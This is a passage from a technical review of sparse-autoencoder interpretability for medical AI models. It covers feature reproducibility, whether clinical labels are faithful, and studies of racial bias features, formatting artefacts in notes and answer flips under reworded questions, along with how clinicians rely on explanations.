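One reply is that general-purpose dictionaries have too little capacity for the range of text they cover. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on layer 20 of two Gemma-2 language models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using only medical text. The text came from about 195,000 examples, mostly exam questions. They compared the results with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on general text.

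The medical dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope at every level of sparsity. Their features were also more clinical, and included infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and fractures of the femur. Gemma Scope's features included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

It is unclear whether the medical list is any more stable. O'Neill and colleagues mention the seed problem as a reason for their work, but their main results don't compare seeds. They trained on about 49 million tokens. In the Gemma-2-2B experiment, only 29% of features matched the large run at close to that amount, although that experiment used general text and different autoencoders. The dictionary also changes when the analyst chooses different text, which is further evidence that the list depends partly on the analyst.

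The least reproducible clinical features reported so far came from the autoencoders for FlatASCEND and the six ECG models, which were trained only on patient data. Restricting the autoencoder to medical data may be worthwhile for language models trained on general internet text, but it has already been tried with health-record models.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude, more defensibly, that a dictionary is a practical way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. People likewise divide the day into hours or nursing shifts, whichever suits the task, without arguing over which division is real.

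This reply works for some claims but not others. Holland and colleagues froze a cirrhosis feature and found that it predicted liver cancer at other hospitals. That finding holds even if autoencoders trained from other seeds wouldn't find the same feature, because anyone can still calculate its value for a new patient. But other claims depend on the dictionary being the right one, such as that the model has 3,072 concepts, that it has no concept of kidney damage, or that it combines exactly these three features to recognise heart failure.

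Some directions should be stable even when the features aren't. The disease-chapter directions in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* are an example, because the decoder turns a difference in average feature scores back into a difference in average reconstructions:

$$W_{dec}\,(\bar{z}_{\text{in}} - \bar{z}_{\text{outside}}) = \bar{\hat{h}}_{\text{in}} - \bar{\hat{h}}_{\text{outside}}$$

The right-hand side contains no individual features. In the time-of-day example, both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so they would give exactly the same direction for "night admissions minus day admissions". Real reconstructions are imperfect, but two good autoencoders should still give nearly the same direction. However, the analyst has to choose the groups of patients in advance, so this approach can't discover concepts that nobody thought to label.

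### From small models to large ones

Most of the clinical evidence on reproducibility comes from models with far fewer than the hundreds of millions of parameters considered here. FlatASCEND has 14.5 million, and the ECG models probably have fewer than 100 million each. The only measurements across a wide range of sizes come from language models, and those results don't all agree.

Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds in the language model Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters), compared with 42% in Pythia 160M (160 million). But the Llama dictionaries had four times as many features, and larger dictionaries reduce overlap even when the model stays the same. The random-network test distinguished trained models from untrained ones less well as size increased. Repeated searches for pathways agreed less in larger models, but the connections they disagreed about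 were also more interchangeable. Peng and colleagues, however, found many persistent features in two large models.

Parameter count may not be the right measure. Pythia 1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia 410M, but it has fewer layers and attention heads and therefore far fewer possible connections, and its circuits agreed slightly better. In architecture, CLMBR-T-Base is closest to Pythia 160M, which also has 12 layers and vectors of the same width. Pythia 160M's figures, 42% of features and 74% of a circuit's connections, are a reasonable first guess for CLMBR-T-Base. They are only a first guess because CLMBR-T-Base was trained on medical codes, which repeat and occur together far more regularly than words do. FlatASCEND shows that a small model trained on such data can still have very unstable features.

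None of these studies varies the size of a medical model while keeping the patients and the autoencoder settings the same. A researcher who did this would have to decide whether a model with vectors twice as wide should get a dictionary twice as large. If it does, any fall in agreement could come from the larger dictionary. If it doesn't, the autoencoder may have too few features for what the larger model has learned. Running both versions, with several seeds and a random copy of each model, would separate these effects and take a small fraction of the compute needed to train the clinical models.

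## Naming a model's components in clinical terms

Even a feature that appeared in every run of an autoencoder would be only a numbered direction. Someone has to give it a name, such as "kidney failure", before a doctor can use it, and the name can be wrong even if the feature is real.

A label is plausible if a clinician who looks at the evidence finds it sensible. It is faithful if it correctly predicts when the component will be active in new patients and how the model's output will change when an analyst alters the component. A label can easily be plausible without being faithful, because a patient with one problem usually has several others, and the model could be responding to any of them.

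### How a component gets its label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The analyst runs many patients through the model and collects those who activate the feature most, say the top 20.
2. She summarises what their records or images have in common.
3. A clinician or a language model reads the summary and proposes a label.
4. A judge, who may also be a language model, receives the label and a set of new patients, half of whom activate the feature. The judge has to pick out that half using only the label. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

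*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) applies a version of this procedure to models that search medical literature, rather than to clinical prediction models. It describes each feature from the texts that activate it most, then tests whether the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts. One example shows how the first step can mislead. A question about how kidney stones affect quality of life activated features labelled "quality of life" (0.58), "kidney stones" (0.50), "kidney disease" (0.26) and "pandemic impact" (0.23). The last feature probably responds to the effects of health problems in general, but texts about a pandemic happen to activate it most strongly.

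The top 20 patients are extreme cases, so a label that fits them may not fit the hundreds who activate the feature moderately. An analyst can reduce this problem by also sampling patients with medium and low activation before choosing a name.

### Kidney failure or frequent creatinine tests

Suppose the 20 patients who most activate a feature in a health-record model all have kidney failure. Their blood is high in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and doctors measure it several times a day. The labels "kidney failure" and "patients whose creatinine is measured often" therefore fit the 20 records equally well.

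The analyst then looks at 1,000 new patients, with these invented results:

| Patients | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure, creatinine measured often | 160 | 128 (80%) |
| Kidney failure, creatinine measured rarely | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Healthy kidneys, creatinine measured often | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Healthy kidneys, creatinine measured rarely | 720 | 36 (5%) |

The feature depends on how often patients are tested, not on their kidney function. Even so, the label "kidney failure" would score well in the fourth step. Of the 230 patients in whom the feature is active, 130 (57%) have kidney failure, and of the 770 others, 700 (91%) do not. In a balanced test, a judge using this label would be right 74% of the time. The label "measured often" would score 89%, but an analyst who had thought only of "kidney failure" would have no reason to look for a better label.

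The 120 patients in the middle two rows show which label fits, because the labels lead to opposite predictions for them. Some patients with kidney failure have few tests because they receive only comfort care, and some with healthy kidneys have many because they take a drug that can damage the kidneys. A small random sample would include few of either, so the analyst has to look for them deliberately.

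She can also edit the records. If the feature represents kidney failure, replacing the high creatinine values with normal ones should switch it off, even if the number of tests stays the same. She can then increase the feature's activation and look at the model's predictions for the next event. Dialysis should become more likely if the label is right. If only further creatinine tests become more likely, "measured often" is the better name.

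The difference would matter at a hospital that tests every patient's creatinine daily. There the feature would be active in most patients, and any prediction that depended on it could be wrong for people with healthy kidneys.

### Traces of earlier care in mammograms

Medical records document what doctors did and what hospitals billed for, as well as what was wrong with the patient. A diagnosis code may appear because a doctor had to justify a test to an insurer, even if the test then ruled the disease out. A model trained to predict the next event in such records is likely to learn these treatment and billing habits too.

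Images also contain signs of the care a patient has received. In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring patterns in Mirai, which predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. They cut 72,268 mammograms from 47,174 patients at NYU Langone Health into small squares, ran the squares through Mirai's image encoder, and grouped squares with similar activations. For each mammogram, they calculated how much of the tissue belonged to each group and fitted a logistic regression to predict cancer within five years.

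Several of the groups associated with higher risk make medical sense. They contained dense tissue, complex streaky patterns, or scattered microcalcifications, which are tiny deposits of calcium. But biopsy clips and skin markers dominated two of the groups. Doctors leave a biopsy clip, a small piece of metal, in the breast to mark where they took a tissue sample. A woman with a clip has already had something suspicious enough to sample, so Jia and colleagues suggest the clip may stand in for a medical history that raises her future risk.

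A group of metal clips is easy to name, but it is harder to state what information the model gets from them. The label "previous biopsy" might describe their function well at this hospital but fail at one where doctors use fewer clips.

The study is better evidence about Mirai's encoder than about its predictions. The regression appears to use the women's actual cancer outcomes, not Mirai's risk scores, so it can't show that the later parts of Mirai use the clips. Digitally removing the clips and running Mirai again would test this directly. The researchers also named the groups by looking at representative squares, without testing the names on new squares.

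Jia and colleagues compared texture measurements and found that the higher-risk squares have more contrast and less uniform tissue. This supports a general label such as "uneven tissue" better than a specific one. The proportion of higher-risk squares also rose with breast density, and the women who contributed them were older on average (59.2 years versus 56.3). Jia and colleagues conclude that the local patterns add information beyond overall density, but they report no analysis that holds density constant.

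### Automatic names for chest X-ray features

Clinicians would need a long time to label a dictionary with thousands of features, so researchers have started to automate both the naming and the testing of names. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and their reports. The autoencoder converts MedCLIP's 512 numbers into 8,192 features, about 30% of which were never active. MedGemma, a medical model that can process images, proposed a name for each feature based on the X-rays that most activated it. To test the name, MedGemma then had to use it to separate X-rays that activated the feature from X-rays that did not.

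For 21 features, MedGemma could use the feature's name to sort the images with more than 70% accuracy, compared with two of MedCLIP's original numbers. The best name, which describes severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air, gave 82% accuracy. Accuracy fell when the team shuffled the names among the features as a control.

The shuffled control is important because an analyst who tests thousands of names will find some that succeed by luck. With 20 images per test, guessing would reach 70% accuracy about 6% of the time. The gap between 21 names and two is less impressive than it sounds because the autoencoder offered far more candidates. If the team tested all of the roughly 5,700 active features and all 512 original numbers, about 0.4% of each group passed. However, the team's accuracy curves, which account for the number of candidates, still favour the sparse features.

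A passing score doesn't show that a name distinguishes its feature from similar ones. Nine of the 21 successful names mention oedema, or fluid in the lungs. One feature is named "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), and another "cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema". Either the autoencoder has divided one concept between two features, or the names leave out whatever distinguishes them. The test can't show which is true, because it compares a feature's images with images that don't activate it, and many of those may show no oedema. As in the creatinine example, a harder test would compare them with images from similar patients, in this case people who have oedema but don't activate the feature.

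Four of the names combine a finding with equipment, such as a cardiac device or a tube in a central vein. These features may respond to the disease, to the equipment, or to both. MedGemma also did both the naming and the judging, so a mistake it makes about chest X-rays could affect both steps and go unnoticed. Renzulli and colleagues acknowledge that medical experts still need to check the names.

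### Components that mix several concepts

Sparse autoencoders reduce the mixing of concepts but don't remove it. Renzulli and colleagues measured how each feature's correlations were spread over the findings recorded for the X-rays. The average entropy was 2.25 bits for sparse features and 2.38 for the original numbers, equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 findings instead of 5.2. This is a small improvement, but findings such as oedema and an enlarged heart often occur together, so even a feature with a single meaning would correlate with several of them.

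Mixed features cause problems when people rely on their names. Wesp and colleagues used a language model to match a written request for abdominal CT images to named features, then retrieved the scans that activated those features. The search returned the right images for DINOv3, which has three features specific to abdominal CT. BiomedParse has no abdomen feature limited to one type of scan, so the language model chose features that mix MRI and CT, and the search returned images of the chest.

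The labelling procedure can also give a precise label to a feature that has no precise meaning. Yeo and colleagues trained a standard autoencoder on an intensive-care model for comparison with their own method. One patient's ten strongest features were active in every patient. A language model had still given them specific labels, which described this patient as having stable vital signs, a fast heart rate with unstable circulation, and low blood pressure that needed drugs. The labels seem to describe the illnesses of whichever patients ranked highest, rather than what the features respond to. Step four would have exposed the problem, because a feature that is active in everybody leaves no inactive patients to tell apart from the active ones.

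A component can also represent a concept too narrow to have a useful name. Holland and colleagues note that standard autoencoders tend to split broad concepts into many specific ones. A model might have separate features for kidney failure in diabetics, after surgery and during dialysis, but none for kidney failure in general. They therefore trained nested dictionaries, like those of Wesp and colleagues, to capture the broader concepts too.

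### Age and disease in brain recordings

Concepts that occur together in patients can be hard to separate inside a model, even if each has a clear name. *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) tests this on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. Slow waves are normal in young children but can be a sign of disease in an awake adult, so a model must account for age to recognise an abnormal recording.

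The team fine-tuned three foundation models, SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM, to distinguish normal from abnormal recordings. The data came from 3,036 people, 917 of whom had abnormal recordings. The team also trained autoencoders on every layer of each model, then tried to remove one concept, such as age, without damaging another, such as disease.

To do this, they found a direction for the concept with logistic regression and ranked the autoencoder's features by how closely they aligned with it. They set the top-ranked features to their average values in a target group, starting with a few and ending with the whole dictionary. Two probes measured how much information about each concept remained. This invented example shows their AUCs when the target is age:

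| Share of features changed | Age, ranked order | Disease, ranked order | Age, random order | Disease, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The team's score is the area between the disease and age curves in ranked order, minus the same area in random order:

$$\tilde{\Delta} = \int_0^1 (\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{disease}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{age}})\,df \;-\; \text{(the same with random order)}$$

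Here *f* is the share of features changed. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.15 and 0.04, so the score is 0.11. A score near zero would mean that the features supposedly about age were no better for removing age than random features.

SleepFM's last two layers passed this test for both age and disease, and LaBraM's last layer passed it for antiseizure medication. In REVE, the probes could easily detect disease, but the team could not selectively remove the information about it from any of the representative layers they describe. Changing the age features in LaBraM's fourth layer damaged the information about both age and disease, which the researchers call a "wrecking-ball" intervention. All three models contained too little information about sex for the test to be useful.

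The entanglement seems to be in the models and is probably not the result of a poor autoencoder, since replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the AUC for abnormal recordings by at most 0.017. This entanglement limits how reliable a feature's label can be. A feature labeled "abnormal EEG" might pass every test on a typical group of patients and still respond partly to their age.

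In the study's best example, the team took an abnormal adult recording, changed up to 164 features in SleepFM's second layer, and used another small network to convert the result into a frequency spectrum. The excess slow waves decreased, the normal alpha rhythm recovered, and the spectrum matched that of healthy adults. A neurologist can check this against what she knows about brain waves, without relying on the words chosen to name the features. But 164 features are 16% of that layer's dictionary of 1,024, so no single component stands for "abnormal".

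Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues acknowledge that changing a feature that appears to have one meaning can still damage other concepts. Their method can test only concepts recorded in the patients' data, so researchers can use it to check names but not to find new ones. As in the ECG comparison, the researchers measured the effects with probes, not with the model's own diagnoses.

### Dictionary entries with variables and time windows

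In the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder of Yeo and colleagues, each dictionary entry already comes with a few clinical variables and time windows (the "islands"), which should make it easier to name. For entry *k*, the activity at hour *t* and the shape of a window are

$$a_k(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v o_{t,v}\,w_{k,v}\,(h_{t,v}\cdot d_k) + b_k\Big), \qquad g(t) = e^{-(t-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

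The model's activation for variable *v* at that hour is *h*, and *w* is the entry's weight on the variable. *o* is 1 if the record contains a measurement and 0 if it doesn't. The vector *d* is the direction the entry detects. If the window is centred on hour 24 and has a width σ of 3 hours, activity counts fully at hour 24, at 61% at hour 27 and at 14% at hour 30.

The dictionary has 1,280 entries, each of which uses at most three variables to reconstruct the model's activations. One entry combines urine output with two waste products, creatinine and urea. A language model labelled it as acute kidney injury with low urine output, and the odds of death were five times as high in patients whose data activated it as in other patients.

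Even so, the formula allows the "measured often" reading. The program scores a window by adding up the activity inside it, and an hour without a measurement adds nothing from that variable. If the constant *b* is zero and each kidney test contributes 2, a patient with six tests near the centre of the window scores three times as high as one with two tests and identical results. The entry therefore reflects how often doctors tested the kidneys as well as what they found.

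### How faithful the entries are

The five intensive-care models in the study predict death, readmission and long stays. All are tiny compared with foundation models, with vectors of 64 to 128 numbers. The faithfulness score is the average change in a model's prediction after the team altered the events that a method ranked highest, so a higher score is better.

The method succeeded on four of the five models when the team replaced each event with the patient's nearest other value. The table also gives the results for replacing events with the median value and for deleting them. Each cell lists the new method's result first, then the best competing method's.

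| Model | Nearest value | Median value | Event deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086 / 0.063 | 0.092 / 0.100 | 0.197 / 0.191 |
| Pretrained transformer | 0.076 / 0.054 | 0.071 / 0.086 | 0.071 / 0.069 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 / 0.062 | 0.099 / 0.098 | 0.118 / 0.143 |
| BAT | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.038 / 0.071 | 0.074 / 0.100 |
| STraTS | 0.016 / 0.071 | 0.015 / 0.106 | 0.067 / 0.252 |

The new method's advantage over older methods depends on how the tester edits the record. It wins on four models with the nearest value, on two with deletion and on only one with the median. It beats random choices in nearly every case, so the entries capture something the models use. The method fails on STraTS, probably because that model repeatedly averages its activations, which blurs the differences between variables that the method needs. When the team replaced the averaging, the score for deaths in MIMIC-III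 rose from 0.015 to 0.044.

The team also had to choose which layer of each model to analyse. For the pretrained transformer, they chose a layer with a faithfulness score of 0.091 on deaths in MIMIC-III over one that scored 0.216, because on several tasks the events highlighted by the higher-scoring layer barely matched a standard score of organ failure. This is a reasonable choice for a tool that doctors have to read, but it puts plausibility ahead of faithfulness.

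### What the clinicians rated

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote the labels. For each entry it received the three main variables, the odds ratio for death and up to 20 example patients. Four hospital doctors, each with at least ten years' experience, then rated a sample of 30 labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their mean ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40.

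These are good marks, and no label received a 1. But the doctors saw the same kind of evidence as the language model, including the examples, so they judged whether each label was a fair summary and did not have to predict which new patients would activate the entry. The ratings therefore cover the first three steps of the labelling procedure, while MedSAE attempted the fourth without a clinician. Agreement between the doctors was only fair, with weighted kappas of 0.11 to 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They often objected to labels that named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when one kind of shock could not be told from another using the variables.

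The names may also reflect the patients more than the model. The team trained dictionaries on all five models and matched the entries of one with those of the other four. Between 78% and 88% of the matched pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, so they would probably receive similar names, but the correlation between their activity across patients was only 0.11 to 0.25. Two models could therefore each have an entry called "acute kidney injury" that is active in largely different patients. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the data largely determine which variables are grouped together, while each model determines when the entries are active and how much they matter.

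Another experiment measured how much a name adds to an explanation. A language model wrote explanations of 50 predictions, using either the labelled entries or a list of important measurements from a standard attribution method. A second language model judged which explanation better identified clinical concepts. Explanations based on the labelled entries won 33 to 15, with two ties. Without the labels, they won only 24 to 23. When the team let a language model summarise the measurements freely, the explanations based on them won 39 to 11.

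The four doctors also preferred the explanations with labelled entries for their clinical concepts, by 39 to 4 in a majority vote. When they judged which explanation was more faithful to its source, 42 of the 50 comparisons were ties. A language model with wide medical knowledge can write a convincing account from almost any list of abnormal results. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that such an explanation can be good without reflecting how the clinical model reached its prediction.

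### Patterns without a medical name

Yeo and colleagues imposed order on their dictionary by sorting the variables into ten groups, nine of them clinical systems such as the kidneys or the lungs, and penalising entries that mix systems. An entry with weights of 0.5 on creatinine, 0.3 on urea and 0.2 on a coma score has 80% of its weight in the kidney system, so its penalty is 0.2. Moving all the weight to kidney variables would bring the penalty to zero, even if the model does not treat them as a group.

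The team tested what happens without this penalty, using one model and deaths in MIMIC-III:

| Version | Faithfulness score | Entries with at least two variables from one system |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.149 | 91.9% |
| Without the penalty | 0.184 | 36.9% |

The entries became harder to read but more faithful. The gain of 0.035 is probably more than noise, since three runs of the full method with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.006, but the team reports only one result without the penalty. Without it, the autoencoder seems to find patterns that span organ systems.

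Illnesses cross those boundaries too. Sepsis can affect temperature, blood pressure and the kidneys at once, and severe liver disease can cause kidney failure. A penalty on mixed entries may therefore suppress some concepts that doctors already have words for.

Yeo and colleagues left the mixed entries unlabelled in their examples. One combines platelets, fibrinogen (a protein needed for clotting) and bilirubin. A doctor might well recognise liver failure, which can disturb all three. Another entry, which combines carbon dioxide in the blood, the amount of haemoglobin in each red cell, and platelets, has no obvious name. This entry could be an accident of training, or a pattern that helps to predict death but that doctors have never described, like the CT feature that Holland and colleagues could not explain.

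Giving a component a familiar clinical name that doesn't fit would make its description more plausible but less faithful to the model. An analyst can instead describe the component by its variables, their direction and its time window, and test that description on new patients. Doctors would find this description harder to remember than a diagnosis, but they would be less likely to assume that the model represents something it doesn't.

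## What functional descriptions let developers, clinicians and regulators do

The description of a feature is useful when it helps a developer repair a fault, a doctor reject a wrong prediction, or a regulator spot an unsafe model. A feature can be real, reproducible and well named without helping any of them. They usually also have a simpler method, such as rewording a prompt or deleting text from a record, so the description has to help more than those methods do.

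The best-documented attempts by developers all involve language models, which process clinical notes or questions about X-rays, not models of coded histories.

### A feature for race

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features related to race in two general language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran discharge summaries from MIMIC-III through each model, recorded every sparse feature's highest activation in each summary, and fitted a probe to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. In both models, the feature with the most weight in the probe responds to references to African American identity. This feature alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

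The features' existing public labels came from general text and poorly described what the features responded to in clinical notes. One feature labelled as vehicle maintenance responded to heart valve replacements. The race feature responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

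Ahsan and Wallace then increased the feature's activation and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. Race did not appear as a reason in any of the models' written explanations, so a developer relying on them would have missed the association. The effect is this large partly because the researchers chose the steering strength that produced the most "yes" answers for the least damage to the text. They also don't report a comparison with random directions.

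They first tried to repair the bias on a simple task, in which the models wrote 500 short patient stories for each condition. The table gives the share of stories about Black patients.

| Condition | Model | No intervention | Prompt against stereotypes | Race feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
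| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature worked better than the prompt. However, the team used the autoencoder's full reconstruction instead of delta mode, so some of the change may come from reconstruction error.

On more realistic tasks, a one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better than switching off race features. The models had to judge from a hospital summary whether a patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or decide whether a patient in pain should receive medication. Ahsan and Wallace made two copies of each case that differed only in the stated race. For fibroids, the gap between the copies was 0.51 on the logit scale, so the odds of a "yes" were about 1.67 times as high for the Black patient. Switching off nine race features reduced the gap to 0.46, which made the odds about 1.58 times as high. Across five tests,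 switching off race features narrowed the gap slightly in two and had no effect in three. The instruction narrowed it significantly in four, but overcorrected in the test on cocaine.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic notes. In this experiment, a developer could have closed the gap by deleting the stated race, because the two copies would then have been identical. A developer could also have found the gap without the feature, by changing one word in the input. The feature is more useful for summaries that never mention race, where its activity on words such as "incarceration" shows a developer which parts of the text the model associates with Black patients.

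### Formatting that predicts death

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used sparse features to stop a model from relying on the layout of its notes. They worked with two clinical language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, which predict from a discharge note whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. About 3.7% of the patients died in that period. The notes contain line breaks, list markers, section headings and the placeholders with which MIMIC's curators replaced identifying details. A model might learn that a certain layout goes with a higher death rate, and then fail at a hospital that lays out its notes differently.

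The method, CAST, starts from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features. A language model labels each feature three times, and CAST treats a feature as an artefact only if all three labels link it to formatting or to the placeholders and mark it as unrelated to mortality. CAST then freezes the network up to the autoencoder's layer, subtracts the artefacts there in delta mode, and trains the later layers on what remains.

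Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with the simpler remedy of deleting the identified artefacts from the text before training. The table gives the AUCs for the TopK version of CAST.

| Model and layer | Fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST | p-value, CAST against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.0002 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.011 |
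| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.009 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.69 |

In every row, CAST did better than deleting the text, though by only 0.003 in the first row, and it did better than fine-tuning in three rows. A version with nested dictionaries significantly outperformed fine-tuning in only one of the four settings. The p-values also account only for variation from the choice of test patients, because the team used a single random seed. The AUC of ordinary ClinicalBERT fine-tuning ranged from 0.825 to 0.842, depending on how many layers the team froze, and CAST's gain over fine-tuning is clearly larger than that 0.017 spread only in the first row.

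The claim that CAST improves calibration also needs caution. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for a survivor), so lower is better. CAST's best score was 0.051, compared with 0.082 for fine-tuning in the same setting, but a model that gave every patient the average risk of 3.6% would score about 0.035. The training inflates the predicted risks by giving extra weight to the rare deaths. A statistician could probably correct most of this inflation without using any features, by lowering one constant as in the earlier example of a hospital with fewer cases.

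Nobody has yet tested whether CAST makes the model more reliable at another hospital, which was the purpose of removing artefacts. MIMIC-III, the team's second test set, comes from the same hospital as the first and supplied 120,000 of the 200,000 notes used to train the autoencoders. The placeholders exist only in the research copy of the records, so a model in everyday use would never receive them as input.

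CAST's audit trail may be more valuable than its gains in accuracy. For each note, the program estimates how much every feature moved the prediction. In 30 notes, ranking the features by these estimates gave almost the same order as switching them off one by one (average rank correlation 0.976). Features for palliative care and for flare-ups of chronic lung disease raised the predicted risk, while features for walking independently lowered it. A feature that responds to a "soft" abdomen raised the predicted risk by more on average than the palliative-care feature, although the team's main list omits it. A soft abdomen is normally reassuring, so a developer would have good reason to check whether the phrase belongs to a template that doctors use for sicker patients.

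### Answers that change with the wording

A third group of faults arises when rewording a question changes a model's answer. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared MedGemma-4B's activations for original and reworded questions about chest X-rays in 158 cases where the answer had flipped between yes and no. Feature 3818 at layer 17, halfway through the network, often changed the most.

The feature seems to respond to formality. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". A casual question containing the word "evidence" produced only 68, so the feature wasn't simply detecting that word. When the feature is active, the model leans towards "no". Removing the change in this feature closed an average of 45% of the gap in the yes-minus-no logit and completely reversed the flip in 23 of the 158 cases.

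Sadanandan and Behzadan then switched the feature off for every question. The simpler alternative was to rewrite each question to fit the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?"

| Method | Questions with a flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 switched off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Questions rewritten | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

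Switching off the feature prevented 48 flips per 1,000 questions but added 13 wrong answers. Rewriting prevented 32 flips and added 6 wrong answers. On PadChest, a set of X-rays from Spain, switching off the feature reduced the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%.

The template should have done much better. Under the study's settings, the model always gives the same answer to the same input, so no answer could have flipped if every version of a question had become identical. The remaining 12.4% suggests that the rewriting left some differences, perhaps "collapsed lung" in one version and "pneumothorax" in another. A more thorough rewriting step might work better than the feature, and a developer could add it without examining the model's internals.

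Retraining a small part of the model, layers 15 to 19, also worked well. On MIMIC X-rays, the share of rewordings that changed an answer fell from 6.7% to 4.2%, and accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.9%. The 6.7% and 4.2% are shares of single rewordings, while the 15.6% in the table seems to be the share of questions with at least one flip. At 2.7 rewordings per question, a 6.7% rate would produce flips in about 17% of questions if flips were independent. Accuracy before any intervention also differs between the two experiments (88.3% here and 78.2% in the other), so they probably used different questions, and we can't compare the remedies exactly. The retrained layers surround layer 17, so the search for the feature may have helped the researchers choose them.

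Consistent answers can still be poor ones. A larger model, MedGemma-27B, flipped its answer on only 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, but it gave the same answer to 85% of them when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image. Switching off feature 3818 slightly reduced MedGemma-4B's agreement with its blank-image answers, from 66.4% to 63.1%, so its improvement didn't come from ignoring the X-ray.

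Sparse features have given developers useful leads, but simpler repairs have usually worked nearly as well or better. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, recommend sparse autoencoders for auditing a trained model, not for validating it clinically. They put the computing cost of one autoencoder for a large language model at $1,000 to $4,000, and the cost of trying several settings at more than $10,000. These figures exclude doctors' time for checking the labels. Trying a new prompt or deleting a word costs almost nothing, so it makes sense for developers to try those first.

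### Doctors and wrong predictions

A doctor can ignore the model's prediction, but she can't retrain the model or switch off its features. An explanation helps her if it makes her more likely to ignore wrong predictions.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran the best-known test of this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians first judged two cases without help, then six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also received heat maps of the parts of the X-ray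 the model had used.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy from 73.0%, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit, but heat maps clearly didn't solve the problem. Some correctly showed that the model was relying on the bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. To benefit, a doctor had to notice this, work out that the model was estimating age, and distrust its diagnosis. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies.

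More recent studies also find that doctors often accept wrong predictions that come with explanations. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. Half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses across the text, image and combined explanations tested, yet 88% of all those surveyed considered it important for AI to explain its diagnoses. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians followed predictions about the need for hospital admission 86% of the time on average, which the researchers interpret as overreliance.

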